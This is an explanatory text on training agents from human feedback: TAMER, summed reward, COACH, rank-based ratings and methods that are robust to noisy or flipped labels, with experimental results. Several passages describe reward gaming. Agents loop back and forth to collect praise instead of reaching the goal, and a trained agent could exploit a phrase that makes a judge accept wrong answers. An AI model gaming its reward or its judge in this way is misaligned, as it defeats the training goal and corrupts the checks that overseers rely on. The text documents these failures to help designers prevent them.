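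Li and colleagues scored their TAMER agent by the standard scoring rule of a game based on Super Mario Bros. Trained by one of the researchers, the agent reached 120 points in 12 episodes, while a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score needed about 500. A more elaborate algorithm reached a similar level in about 50 episodes and had 149 points, close to the maximum, after 300. The TAMER agent didn't find an optimal policy.

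The main drawback of this approach is that the trainer has to micromanage. The reward model encodes which action to take in each situation but not the goal, so if someone leaves a box in the corridor, the robot has no basis for finding another route.

### A reward to add up, and the loops it can create

If the agent adds up future scores, the trainer could in principle praise only the arrival at the charger and let the agent work out the route. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms add up future environment reward in this way, with discount factors rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that researchers using human scores had mostly chosen lower values, between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second later counted for 13% of its value.

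One suspected reason that high discount factors fail is that people give so much praise. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise to agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

With so much praise, some loop of behaviour will probably earn more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone call this a *positive circuit*. In the corridor, five steps to the charger at +1 each are worth

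$$V_{\text{goal}} = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 .$$

Stepping forward and back forever, for alternating scores of +1 and −0.5, is worth

$$V_{\text{loop}} = 1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma^2 - 0.5\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1 - 0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} .$$

| Discount factor | Walk to the charger | Step back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 25.4 |
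| 1 | 5 | unlimited |

The loop becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.94. At 0.99, the owner would have to give more than 21 extra points for reaching the charger to make it worthwhile. At 1, no bonus would be large enough.

Knox and Stone tested this first with recorded scores. They took 19 reward models from people who had used TAMER to train the hill-climbing car, and trained new agents on each model with 15 different discount factors. For each model, only the discount factor changed, so any difference in behaviour came from how the agent used the scores. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car had not reached the goal when time ran out. With 0.99, 18 of them did. For every model, the agent also collected more predicted human reward per episode at 1 than at 0. They watched five of the failed agents, and each was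 repeating a loop of behaviour.

Trainers might have scored differently if they had been watching an agent that looked ahead. In a second experiment, online workers therefore trained a simulated robot live, with a discount factor that ranged from 0 to 1 across groups. The robot had to cross a grid of 30 squares to reach water, and the workers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The agent recalculated its plan about 40 times per step, so poor planning was unlikely to explain a failure. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose, and the difference in success between the groups at 0 and 1 was highly significant even though each group had only 7 to 10 people.

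Of the 42 reward models from this experiment, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Even half of the workers who gave mostly negative scores had created one. Some workers adapted, and at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 most of them gave more criticism than praise. One worker in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to have any effect.

The designer could make every score negative, so that finishing quickly gives the agent a higher total, but this solves the problem only if every ending is a good one. If the corridor has a staircase, and falling down it ends the episode, the robot could avoid further negative scores by falling.

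Knox and Stone preferred to remove the ending. In their *continuing* version of the task, a robot that reaches the goal is put back at the start, and later rewards still count. In the corridor, the robot earns +1 on every step while it keeps walking to the charger. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards add up to 100, against 25.4 for the loop. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, so a generous trainer does less harm.

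Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this change and about 20 people in each group. Success rates were now similar for all discount factors below 1, and the 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. The agents in this group had also learned something about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone placed the successfully trained agents in ten squares off the usual path, 18 of the 19 agents in the 0.99 group reached the goal from every square. When they blocked the usual path, 9 of those 19 found another way, but none of the agents with discount factors below 0.9 did. Some agents may have visited the off-path squares more often during training, which could explain part of the difference in the first test.

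This success depended on the agent recalculating the value of every square many times per step, which is impossible in most real tasks. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updates squares near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, even in the continuing version. They attribute this to all values starting at zero, so that praise makes familiar squares look better than unexplored ones and the agent stays near them. They recommend ignoring future scores in current applications and leaving summed human reward to research.

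### Praise relative to current behaviour: COACH

TAMER and summed reward both assume that a given action in a given situation deserves roughly the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. Workers scored each step with a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers told them in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a needlessly long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

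The dog's behaviour was pre-programmed. In the first two rounds it matched the description, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers then compared the scores for the first step of the third round, which was the same step from the same square for every dog. On average, workers whose dog had been bad gave it +9.8, those with an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the others. A reward model that depends only on the state and action can't fit these scores, because it has to assign a single number to the step.

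MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that human scores resemble the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. For example, the robot three steps from its charger might also be able to stand still. If it walks straight to the charger after this step, a step toward the charger has a value of 6.2, standing still 4.6 and a step away 3.1. Standing still then has an advantage of +1.5 for a robot that currently steps away, but −1.6 for one that already steps toward the charger. The owner can therefore consistently praise standing still early in training and criticise it once the robot has improved.

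The advantage also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts an action, which would explain why people praise less as training goes on, though they may just be tired. But people's scores don't always match the advantage. A dog whose performance stays alright has an advantage of zero, but workers gave it clearly negative scores, perhaps because they expected it to improve.

*COACH* (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses scores of this kind to change the policy directly, without fitting a reward model. If $f$ is the score and $\theta$ are the policy's adjustable numbers, the update is

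$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)} .$$

Changing $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. A positive score moves the policy in that direction, and a negative score moves it the other way. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for common actions getting more updates. If the scores equal the advantage, the average update increases the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

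For live training, COACH also has to deal with delay. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they applied each score to the action from six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds. They also kept a running sum of past gradients, called an *eligibility trace*, so that a score could affect earlier actions:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)} .$$

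Scores of +1 and −1 used $\lambda = 0.95$, so an action one second earlier counted for about a fifth as much as the latest one. The trainer used a special score of +4 to reward a long sequence of actions at once. For this score, $\lambda$ was $0.9999$, so an action a minute earlier still counted for more than 80% as much as the latest one.

COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed at the two that the trainer taught by combining simpler skills. Part of the reason was that weak praise can make TAMER unlearn a good action. The researchers taught a TAMER robot to stay put near a ball, using many rapid presses, and to drive forward near a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single +1, it drove forward. The earlier presses had taught the model to predict a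 high score for staying, so the +1 lowered that prediction until driving forward looked better. Under COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely. However, the only trainer in this comparison was one of the researchers, who chose strategies that suit COACH, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary people would get the same benefit.

### When COACH fails, and the episodic version

A designer usually can't know in advance what kind of score a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore analyses COACH with three kinds: the immediate reward for a step, a mark of 1 for the action the trainer would have chosen and 0 for any other, and the advantage. The paper concludes that COACH should work with advantages but can settle on a bad policy with the other two, because its update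 leaves out the discount factor.

A five-state example illustrates the problem. From the starting state, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1, so it always goes left. If the task's discount factor is 0.5, COACH takes the path worth 9 instead of the one worth 10.

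Their variant, *episodic COACH* or E-COACH, counts the steps $t$ since the episode began and makes two changes. The trace no longer fades, and each update includes the discount:

$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f\, e .$$

To see why this works, add up all the updates in an episode and group them by action. Each action's gradient ends up multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and by the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones. What happens next depends on the scores:

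- If they are immediate rewards, the sum is an estimate of the action's Q-value, and E-COACH makes the same average update as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
- If they are advantages, the later ones average out to zero, which leaves the advantage of the action itself.
- If they are marks of 1 and 0, a policy that always matches the trainer's choice earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and any departure from it loses a term.

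The argument for marks of 1 and 0 holds only if the task never ends. If the episode ends at the charger, the positive circuit is a problem again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, five correct steps to the charger earn 4.9, while alternating correct and incorrect steps forever earns about 50. The proofs also require perfectly consistent scores, and they guarantee only that the policy stops at a local optimum or a saddle point (where the slope is zero but better policies are nearby).

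Shah and colleagues also compared the algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid, where a program supplied the scores. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of score. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards, as expected, because it doesn't look ahead. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since they cite evidence that human trainers don't typically give immediate rewards.

### Ratings as ranks: R4

TAMER, summed reward and COACH all use the size of a score. A person who rates one walk 8 and another 4 may only mean that the first is better. Kharyal and colleagues designed their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), to use only this order. People rate recorded clips, and training repeats the following steps:

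1. Draw one clip from each rating class, such as one "bad", one "neutral" and one "good".
2. Use the reward model to compute each clip's predicted return.
3. Rank the clips by predicted return, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest, where $n$ is the number of classes.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between predicted rank and rating,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2 ,$$

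where $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is the clip's predicted rank and $c(\tau_i)$ is its rating class.

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no gradient for training. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly. Predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and might have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

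An older rating-based method sets a band of returns for each rating and pulls each clip's predicted return toward the middle of its band. This can rule out the rater's real reward function, because clips with the same rating needn't be equally good. R4 lets the returns of clips with the same rating differ by any amount, and a rater can add a new rating level partway through.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward model reaches zero loss exactly when it ranks every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. The proof allows for errors in the soft ranks of up to about 0.41 with four classes and 0.29 with twelve. R4 is therefore guaranteed not to exclude the rater's own reward function, but many other reward functions can produce the same order. For example, if all the clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward for every step changes no ranks. In a task that ends at a goal,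 the same change can create a positive circuit, a loop whose total reward is above zero.

The proof also assumes *noise-free* ratings. The rater must have one fixed reward function, and each class must cover its own range of returns, with no clip in the wrong class. For noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues offer a simpler analysis. If $\mu(\tau)$ is the average rating that clip $\tau$ would get, the expected loss for the clip is

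$$\big(\hat R(\tau) - \mu(\tau)\big)^2 + \text{the variance of its ratings}.$$

The model can't change the variance, so the best it can do is match the average rating. Suppose a good clip gets a 2 in 70% of cases and a 0 otherwise, while a mediocre clip always gets a 1. The averages are 1.4 and 1, so the good clip still ranks higher. But if raters on average prefer the dawdling walk to the direct one, R4 will learn the wrong order. The analysis leaves out that wrong ratings also affect which clips training draws together.

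In simulations, a program rated clips according to the environment reward. In four of six tasks, agents trained with R4 ended with higher returns than agents trained with four other methods. Kharyal and colleagues also found that R4's reward models generally ranked trajectories in closer agreement with the environment reward, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

Their study with eight human raters, described earlier, is a harder test, because human ratings are unlikely to be noise-free. Seven participants rated a robot arm that had to reach a target, six rated a one-legged hopping robot, and some put only a single clip in a class. Agents trained on these ratings finished with the following average environment returns:

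| Robot | R4 | Older rating method |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −28 | −45 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

On the arm, R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones. But the participants had help from instructions that described which behaviours were better and worse for each robot, and they could skip any clip they were unsure about. The hopper's clips may also have been easy to rank because they ended early when the robot fell, so a reward model could have put many of them in the right order just by giving a fixed reward for every step.

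### Choosing an interpretation

It is best to start by finding out how trainers score. A designer can do this by copying the virtual dog experiment, showing trainers the same step after a good run and after a bad one. If the scores change sign, a single reward for each state and action won't describe them. Telling trainers what to score ("was that the right move?" or "was that better than last time?") also helps, although they may not follow the instruction.

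For live scores in a task that ends at a goal, TAMER is the safest default because it can't get stuck in a positive circuit. Its trainers should keep their praise at a steady strength and know how the algorithm handles silence. If trainers naturally praise improvement and then taper off, COACH is a better match. E-COACH makes more sense if trainers may be giving immediate rewards, or marking actions right or wrong in a task that doesn't end. Neither version of COACH produces a reward model, so the designer has no learned reward to compare with environment reward and can test only the policy.

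Adding up the scores is worth the risk when the agent has to find its own route or cope with changes. The designer should then make the task continuing if possible and, before relying on the reward model, check for loops whose learned rewards add up to more than zero. In a small task, a program can check every loop. In a large one, a warning sign is predicted reward that keeps rising while the agent takes longer to finish.

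Treating scores as ranks works well when people rate recordings and each person uses the scale differently. Kharyal and colleagues fitted a separate reward model for each participant, which is sensible because two people may give the same behavior a 4 and a 7. If a live trainer's standards drift, the designer can also convert the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time.

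## Learning despite random errors

Suppose the designer knows what the owner's labels mean, and the only remaining problem is that the owner labels some pairs of walks wrongly by accident. The owner doesn't have to label each pair many times to reveal the better walk, because one reward model has to fit all the pairs at once. A wrong label on one pair conflicts with the labels on similar pairs, so the best overall fit tends to be close to the right answer.

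Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, observed this with language models as raters. The models compared successive positions in a grid world where an agent had to reach a target. In the simplest version, Mixtral ranked 76% of 1,000 pairs correctly, and a scoring model fitted to its rankings got 89% right. Averaging helps only if the rankings contain some signal, however. In a harder version, a weaker language model ranked 54% of pairs correctly, and the scoring model fitted to its rankings got only 55% right.

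Averaging out random errors also takes many labels. Robot experiments often use only a few hundred or a few thousand, and a large neural network can memorise the wrong ones. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that having 10% of labels wrong can badly damage the result. Researchers either correct for a known error rate or try to find the individual errors.

### Undoing a known flip rate

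Let $P$ be the probability that a person's real judgement favours the first of two clips. Suppose each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the clips show. The label favours the first clip if the judgement did and no flip occurred, or if the judgement favoured the second clip and a flip occurred:

$$Q = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P .$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the designer observes $Q = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Solving for $P$ gives $(0.68 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8$, the original value. As long as $e$ is below one half, $Q$ is above one half exactly when $P$ is, so such flips weaken the observed preference without reversing it.

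The correction has a price, because dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies chance variation. With $n$ labels, the variance of the recovered estimate is

$$\frac{Q(1-Q)}{n(1-2e)^2} .$$

In the example, the division alone multiplies the number of labels needed for the same precision by $1/0.36$, or about 2.8. Labels that split 68 to 32 also vary more than labels that split 80 to 20, which brings the total to about 3.8. The cost rises steeply as $e$ approaches one half:

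| Flip rate | Observed share when $P = 0.8$ | Labels needed to match 100 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 188 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 378 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 920 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 3,850 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 15,600 |

At 0.5, the labels contain no information and no number of them is enough.

Ignoring the flips also distorts the size of the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 0.8 means a reward gap of 1.39, but 20% flips reduce the observed preference to 0.68, which implies a gap of 0.75. If walk A beats B by 1.39 and B beats C by the same amount, A should beat C by 2.77. With the flips, the labels imply gaps of 0.75 between A and B, 0.75 between B and C, and 1.18 between A and C. No reward model can fit all three, because the first two add up to 1.51.

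The simplest remedy is to have the model predict the labels with their errors included. If each label has a probability $e$ of being flipped, and the reward model gives the chosen clip a probability $p$ of being better, the loss for that label becomes $-\log\,[\,e + (1-2e)p\,]$. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same correction with $e = 0.05$, because a random answer is wrong half the time.

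The other remedy, which builds on work by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013, changes the loss directly. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss for the label that the person gave, and $\ell'$ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e} .$$

To see why it works, take a pair whose correct label has loss $\ell_1$ and whose wrong label has loss $\ell_2$. The person gives the correct label with probability $1-e$ and the wrong one with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

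$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\ell_1 - e\,\ell_2\big] + e\big[(1-e)\ell_2 - e\,\ell_1\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell_1 = \ell_1 .$$

The terms in $\ell_2$ cancel, and on average the model trains on the clean loss. But as $p$ approaches 1, $\ell$ goes to zero and $\ell'$ to infinity, so this corrected loss falls without limit. When labels are limited, a network flexible enough to memorise them can keep lowering the loss by making ever more extreme predictions. The other corrected loss never falls below $-\log(1-e)$, so it is safer for a small dataset.

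Both corrections need the right $e$. If the designer in the example assumes a flip rate of 0.1, the recovered preference is 0.73 instead of 0.8. An assumed rate of 0.3 gives 0.95, and 0.35 gives an impossible 1.1. The repeat check on the crowdworkers who judged the robot arm suggested an error rate between 14% and 24%, which still leaves the recovered preference anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. One set of comparisons can't determine $e$, because a 68% majority could equally come from people who make no errors and prefer that option 68% of the time.

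### Correcting a yes/no judge

When language models practise mathematics or programming, another model often judges each answer right or wrong. The two kinds of mistake then usually have different rates. Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $f_-$ the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). If $v$ is the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the corrected reward is

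$$\hat v = \frac{v - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-} .$$

With $f_+ = 0.1$ and $f_- = 0.2$, a yes gives a reward of 1.29 and a no gives −0.14. A right answer gets a yes 80% of the time, so its reward averages 1, while a wrong answer gets a yes 10% of the time, so its reward averages 0. The same formula works for a person who marks behaviour good or bad.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A variant, Dr.GRPO, skips the division. For Dr.GRPO, the paper proves that the corrected rewards give the same average update as true rewards, provided the error rates $f_+$ and $f_-$ are right. Without the correction,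 errors shrink the average update, multiplying it by $1 - f_+ - f_-$. The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't shrink with it, so training settles at a lower accuracy.

The formula alone has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the formula out. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards.

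The first experiment added random errors to true rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correcting for these errors raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for error-free rewards. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%.

They then used real reward models as judges and estimated their error rates on about 1,500 held-out examples. One mathematics judge accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. With this judge, the correction raised a small Llama model's score from 52.5% to 59.2%, a gain of 6.7 points. The other three combinations of model and judge gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. In programming, the judge accepted 53% of wrong answers, and the gains were 1.5 points (from 9.0% to 10.5%) and 0.1 points.

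The correction may not have produced these gains by removing errors. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for the whole dataset, so in Dr.GRPO the correction multiplies every reward difference by the same constant, about 1.7 for the mathematics judge above. Weakening the drift penalty would give the same balance between reward and penalty. In one of the tests with artificial errors, the Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards but only 65.7% with error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction has a regularising effect. But corrected verdicts can't contain more information than error-free ones, so the larger reward scale may have suited this model.

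Some of the smaller gains may also be due to chance. For ordinary GRPO, the researchers tried the formula without the adjusted standard deviation. According to their algebra, this should change nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one judge and rose slightly with the other.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the same formula to agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model looked at the instruction and the final screenshot, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their tasks to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system, and trained a separate agent for each system. The agents' success rates on three benchmarks were as follows:

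| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

On average, corrected verdicts added 12.6 points to the starting rate, 5.1 more than raw verdicts did. When one agent trained on all three systems, that advantage was only 1.4 to 2 points.

Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may change during training, because an improving agent reaches screens that the calibration tasks didn't include. The rates could easily get worse. El Mansouri and colleagues mention judges that accept wrong solutions because of a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step". An agent that learns to use such a phrase will raise the false-positive rate well above the measured one.

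### Dropping suspect labels: RIME

If nobody knows the error rate, the training procedure can look for labels that don't fit. Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that the partly trained reward model finds very unlikely is therefore suspect. The method works as follows:

1. Before anyone gives labels, the robot explores, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward model learns to predict this reward, so it doesn't start from random values.
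2. Once labels arrive, compute the loss $-\ln p$ for each one, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to that label.
3. Keep the labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. Reverse the labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gives them a probability of less than one in a thousand.
5. Train on the kept and reversed labels, ignore the rest, and repeat.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least $\exp(-\rho)$, which leaves at most $1-\exp(-\rho)$ for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong label must therefore be at least

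$$-\ln\big(1-\exp(-\rho)\big) \approx -\ln\rho + \rho/2 .$$

If correct labels have a loss of at most $\rho = 0.1$, wrong ones have a loss of at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. RIME raises the threshold between them by a margin that depends on how much the losses vary, because correct labels for unfamiliar behaviour can also have high losses.

The guarantee fails when two clips are close in quality. If they are equally good, the model should give each label a probability of one half, so a correct label and a wrong one produce the same loss.

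Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, a filtering method, on six simulated robot tasks. A program chose the clip with the higher environment return and then flipped up to 30% of its choices at random. RIME outperformed all four comparison methods on five tasks and roughly matched the best of them on the sixth. In a button-pressing task with 30% of choices flipped and 20,000 labels, RIME succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. With 10,000 labels, RIME's success rate fell to 39%.

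Five students with no robotics background also compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. They gave 100 labels, and nearly 40% of these disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This result is encouraging, but it is hard to explain if the disagreements were random flips. At a flip rate of 40%, 100 labels are worth about four clean ones at best, which seems too few to teach a backflip. More likely, many of the disagreements were over closely matched clips, or the students had reasonable preferences that the experts' function didn't capture.

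### Treating errors as rare outliers: R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are fine and a few are wrong in arbitrary ways, perhaps because someone sabotaged them. Their method, R3M, gives each label $i$ its own adjustable correction $\delta_i$:

$$P(\text{label } i) = \sigma(\Delta_i + \delta_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

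Here $\Delta_i$ is the model's total reward for the chosen clip minus its total for the other one. A large $\delta_i$ can explain away any label, so the loss includes a penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$. Training alternates between updating the reward model and setting each correction to its best value,

$$\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - \Delta_i,\; 0\} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the logarithm is zero, so a label that agrees with the reward model gets no correction, and one that contradicts it by 3 points gets a correction of 3.

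Under the ordinary loss, a label with probability $p$ pulls on the reward model with strength $1-p$. R3M caps this strength at $\lambda$, which reduces the contradictory label's pull in the example from 0.95 to 0.5.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward estimate converges as fast as it would with clean data if the number of corrupted labels is no larger than the number of state–action pairs. The proof covers one-step tasks with finitely many states and actions. It also requires the share of corrupted labels to shrink to zero as the dataset grows, which rules out a constant error rate such as one label in ten. At the penalty strength used in the theorem, any nonzero correction adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so every $\delta_i$ is zero and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that a few bad labels do limited harm, but not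 that R3M reduces that harm.

The evidence for R3M comes from experiments on three simulated robots with three kinds of simulated error, where it beat the ordinary loss in all but one setting. For example, when random errors were fairly common, a four-legged robot trained with R3M reached 85% of the return it could get by training on the environment reward, compared with 67% for the ordinary loss.

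For language models, the researchers combined R3M with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats the increase in a response's log-probability, relative to the starting model, as its reward. With the original labels of a dialogue dataset, another language model chose R3M's answers over the starting model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for plain DPO. On a summarisation dataset, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. Training with DPO, removing the pairs it identified as doubtful and training again reached 62.6% on summaries, but took twice as much computation.

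### Losses that ignore extreme points: Hölder-DPO

Capping each label's influence still leaves wrong labels with some influence. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) want a wrong label's influence to fall to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. Statisticians call this property *redescending*. The paper proves that DPO lacks this property, as do four of its variants, including R-DPO, which applies the $(1-2e)$ correction to DPO's loss.

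Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, minimises

$$-\frac{1+\gamma}{N}\sum_i p_i^{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$, $N$ is the number of labels, and $\gamma$ (not a discount factor here) controls how strongly the loss ignores unlikely labels. Differentiating the loss shows that a label's pull is proportional to $p^\gamma(1-p)^2$. This is close to zero both for labels that the model already predicts well and for those it considers nearly impossible. The labels in between do most of the teaching.

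The guarantee assumes that the correct model would give flipped labels probabilities close to zero, which again excludes close comparisons. It also covers only a very small share of flipped labels, so evidence about heavy corruption has to come from experiments. Nor does it cover the case where a model trained with a redescending loss becomes confidently wrong early in training. The correct labels then have almost no influence on the model and can't correct it.

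In one test of Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the known reward. They removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, then flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 rated the Hölder-DPO model's answers above the dataset's preferred answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for R-DPO.

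The trained model can also estimate how many labels are wrong and flag the least likely ones. In the film test, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of about 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default setting of $\gamma = 2$ gave an estimate of 24%, although 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Setting $\gamma$ to 6 gave 41%, but choosing that value required knowing the true rate. On the public HH-RLHF data, Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of the labels are wrong, while R3M treats 1.2% as outliers and Cleanlab flagged 39%. These figures depend heavily on each method's assumptions.

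### Flip rates that vary by example: FA-DPO

A rater is more likely to slip when comparing two long, difficult answers than two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair $x$ its own flip rate,

$$\varepsilon_x = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + w_0),$$

where $h(x)$ lists the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart their rewards are. The weights $w$ and $w_0$ are learned. The method, FA-DPO, puts this rate into the observed-probability loss, $-\log\,[\,\varepsilon_x + (1-2\varepsilon_x)p\,]$, and alternates between training the flip model and the language model. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect on the language model. Above 0.5, FA-DPO trains the model toward the opposite label.

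Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip rates are correct, training with this loss produces the same model as training on clean data. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are correct. Each proof assumes that one model is already correct, so neither guarantees that both will become correct when trained together.

The main test used a one-billion-parameter model and two preference datasets. At a flip rate of 40%, FA-DPO picked the better answer in 70.8% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, compared with 54.1% for the best of five other methods. On the other dataset, the figures were 98.8% and 62.0%. However, the researchers generated the flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, so the method already had suitable features for detecting them. With no added flips, its lead on UltraFeedback shrank to 2.3 points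 in accuracy, and its answers won no more often than plain DPO's.

The methods differ most in how they treat surprising labels. This table shows how hard a label pulls, depending on the probability that the current model gives to it. Only comparisons within a row matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale:

| Loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
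| R-DPO, flip rate 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| R3M, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FA-DPO, flip rate 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Unlike the other methods, which estimate which labels are wrong, R-DPO gives every label more influence on training. It relies on the errors cancelling out, so it needs a large dataset.

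### Simulated raters and real people

Most of these tests used simulated errors. A common source is B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark whose simulated raters each depart from the environment reward in a particular way:

- The *random* rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- The *mistaken* rater gives the right answer and then flips it with a fixed probability.
- The *short-sighted* rater gives more weight to the end of each clip.
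- The *skipping* rater declines to answer when both clips have low returns.
- The *undecided* rater calls two clips equal when their returns are close.

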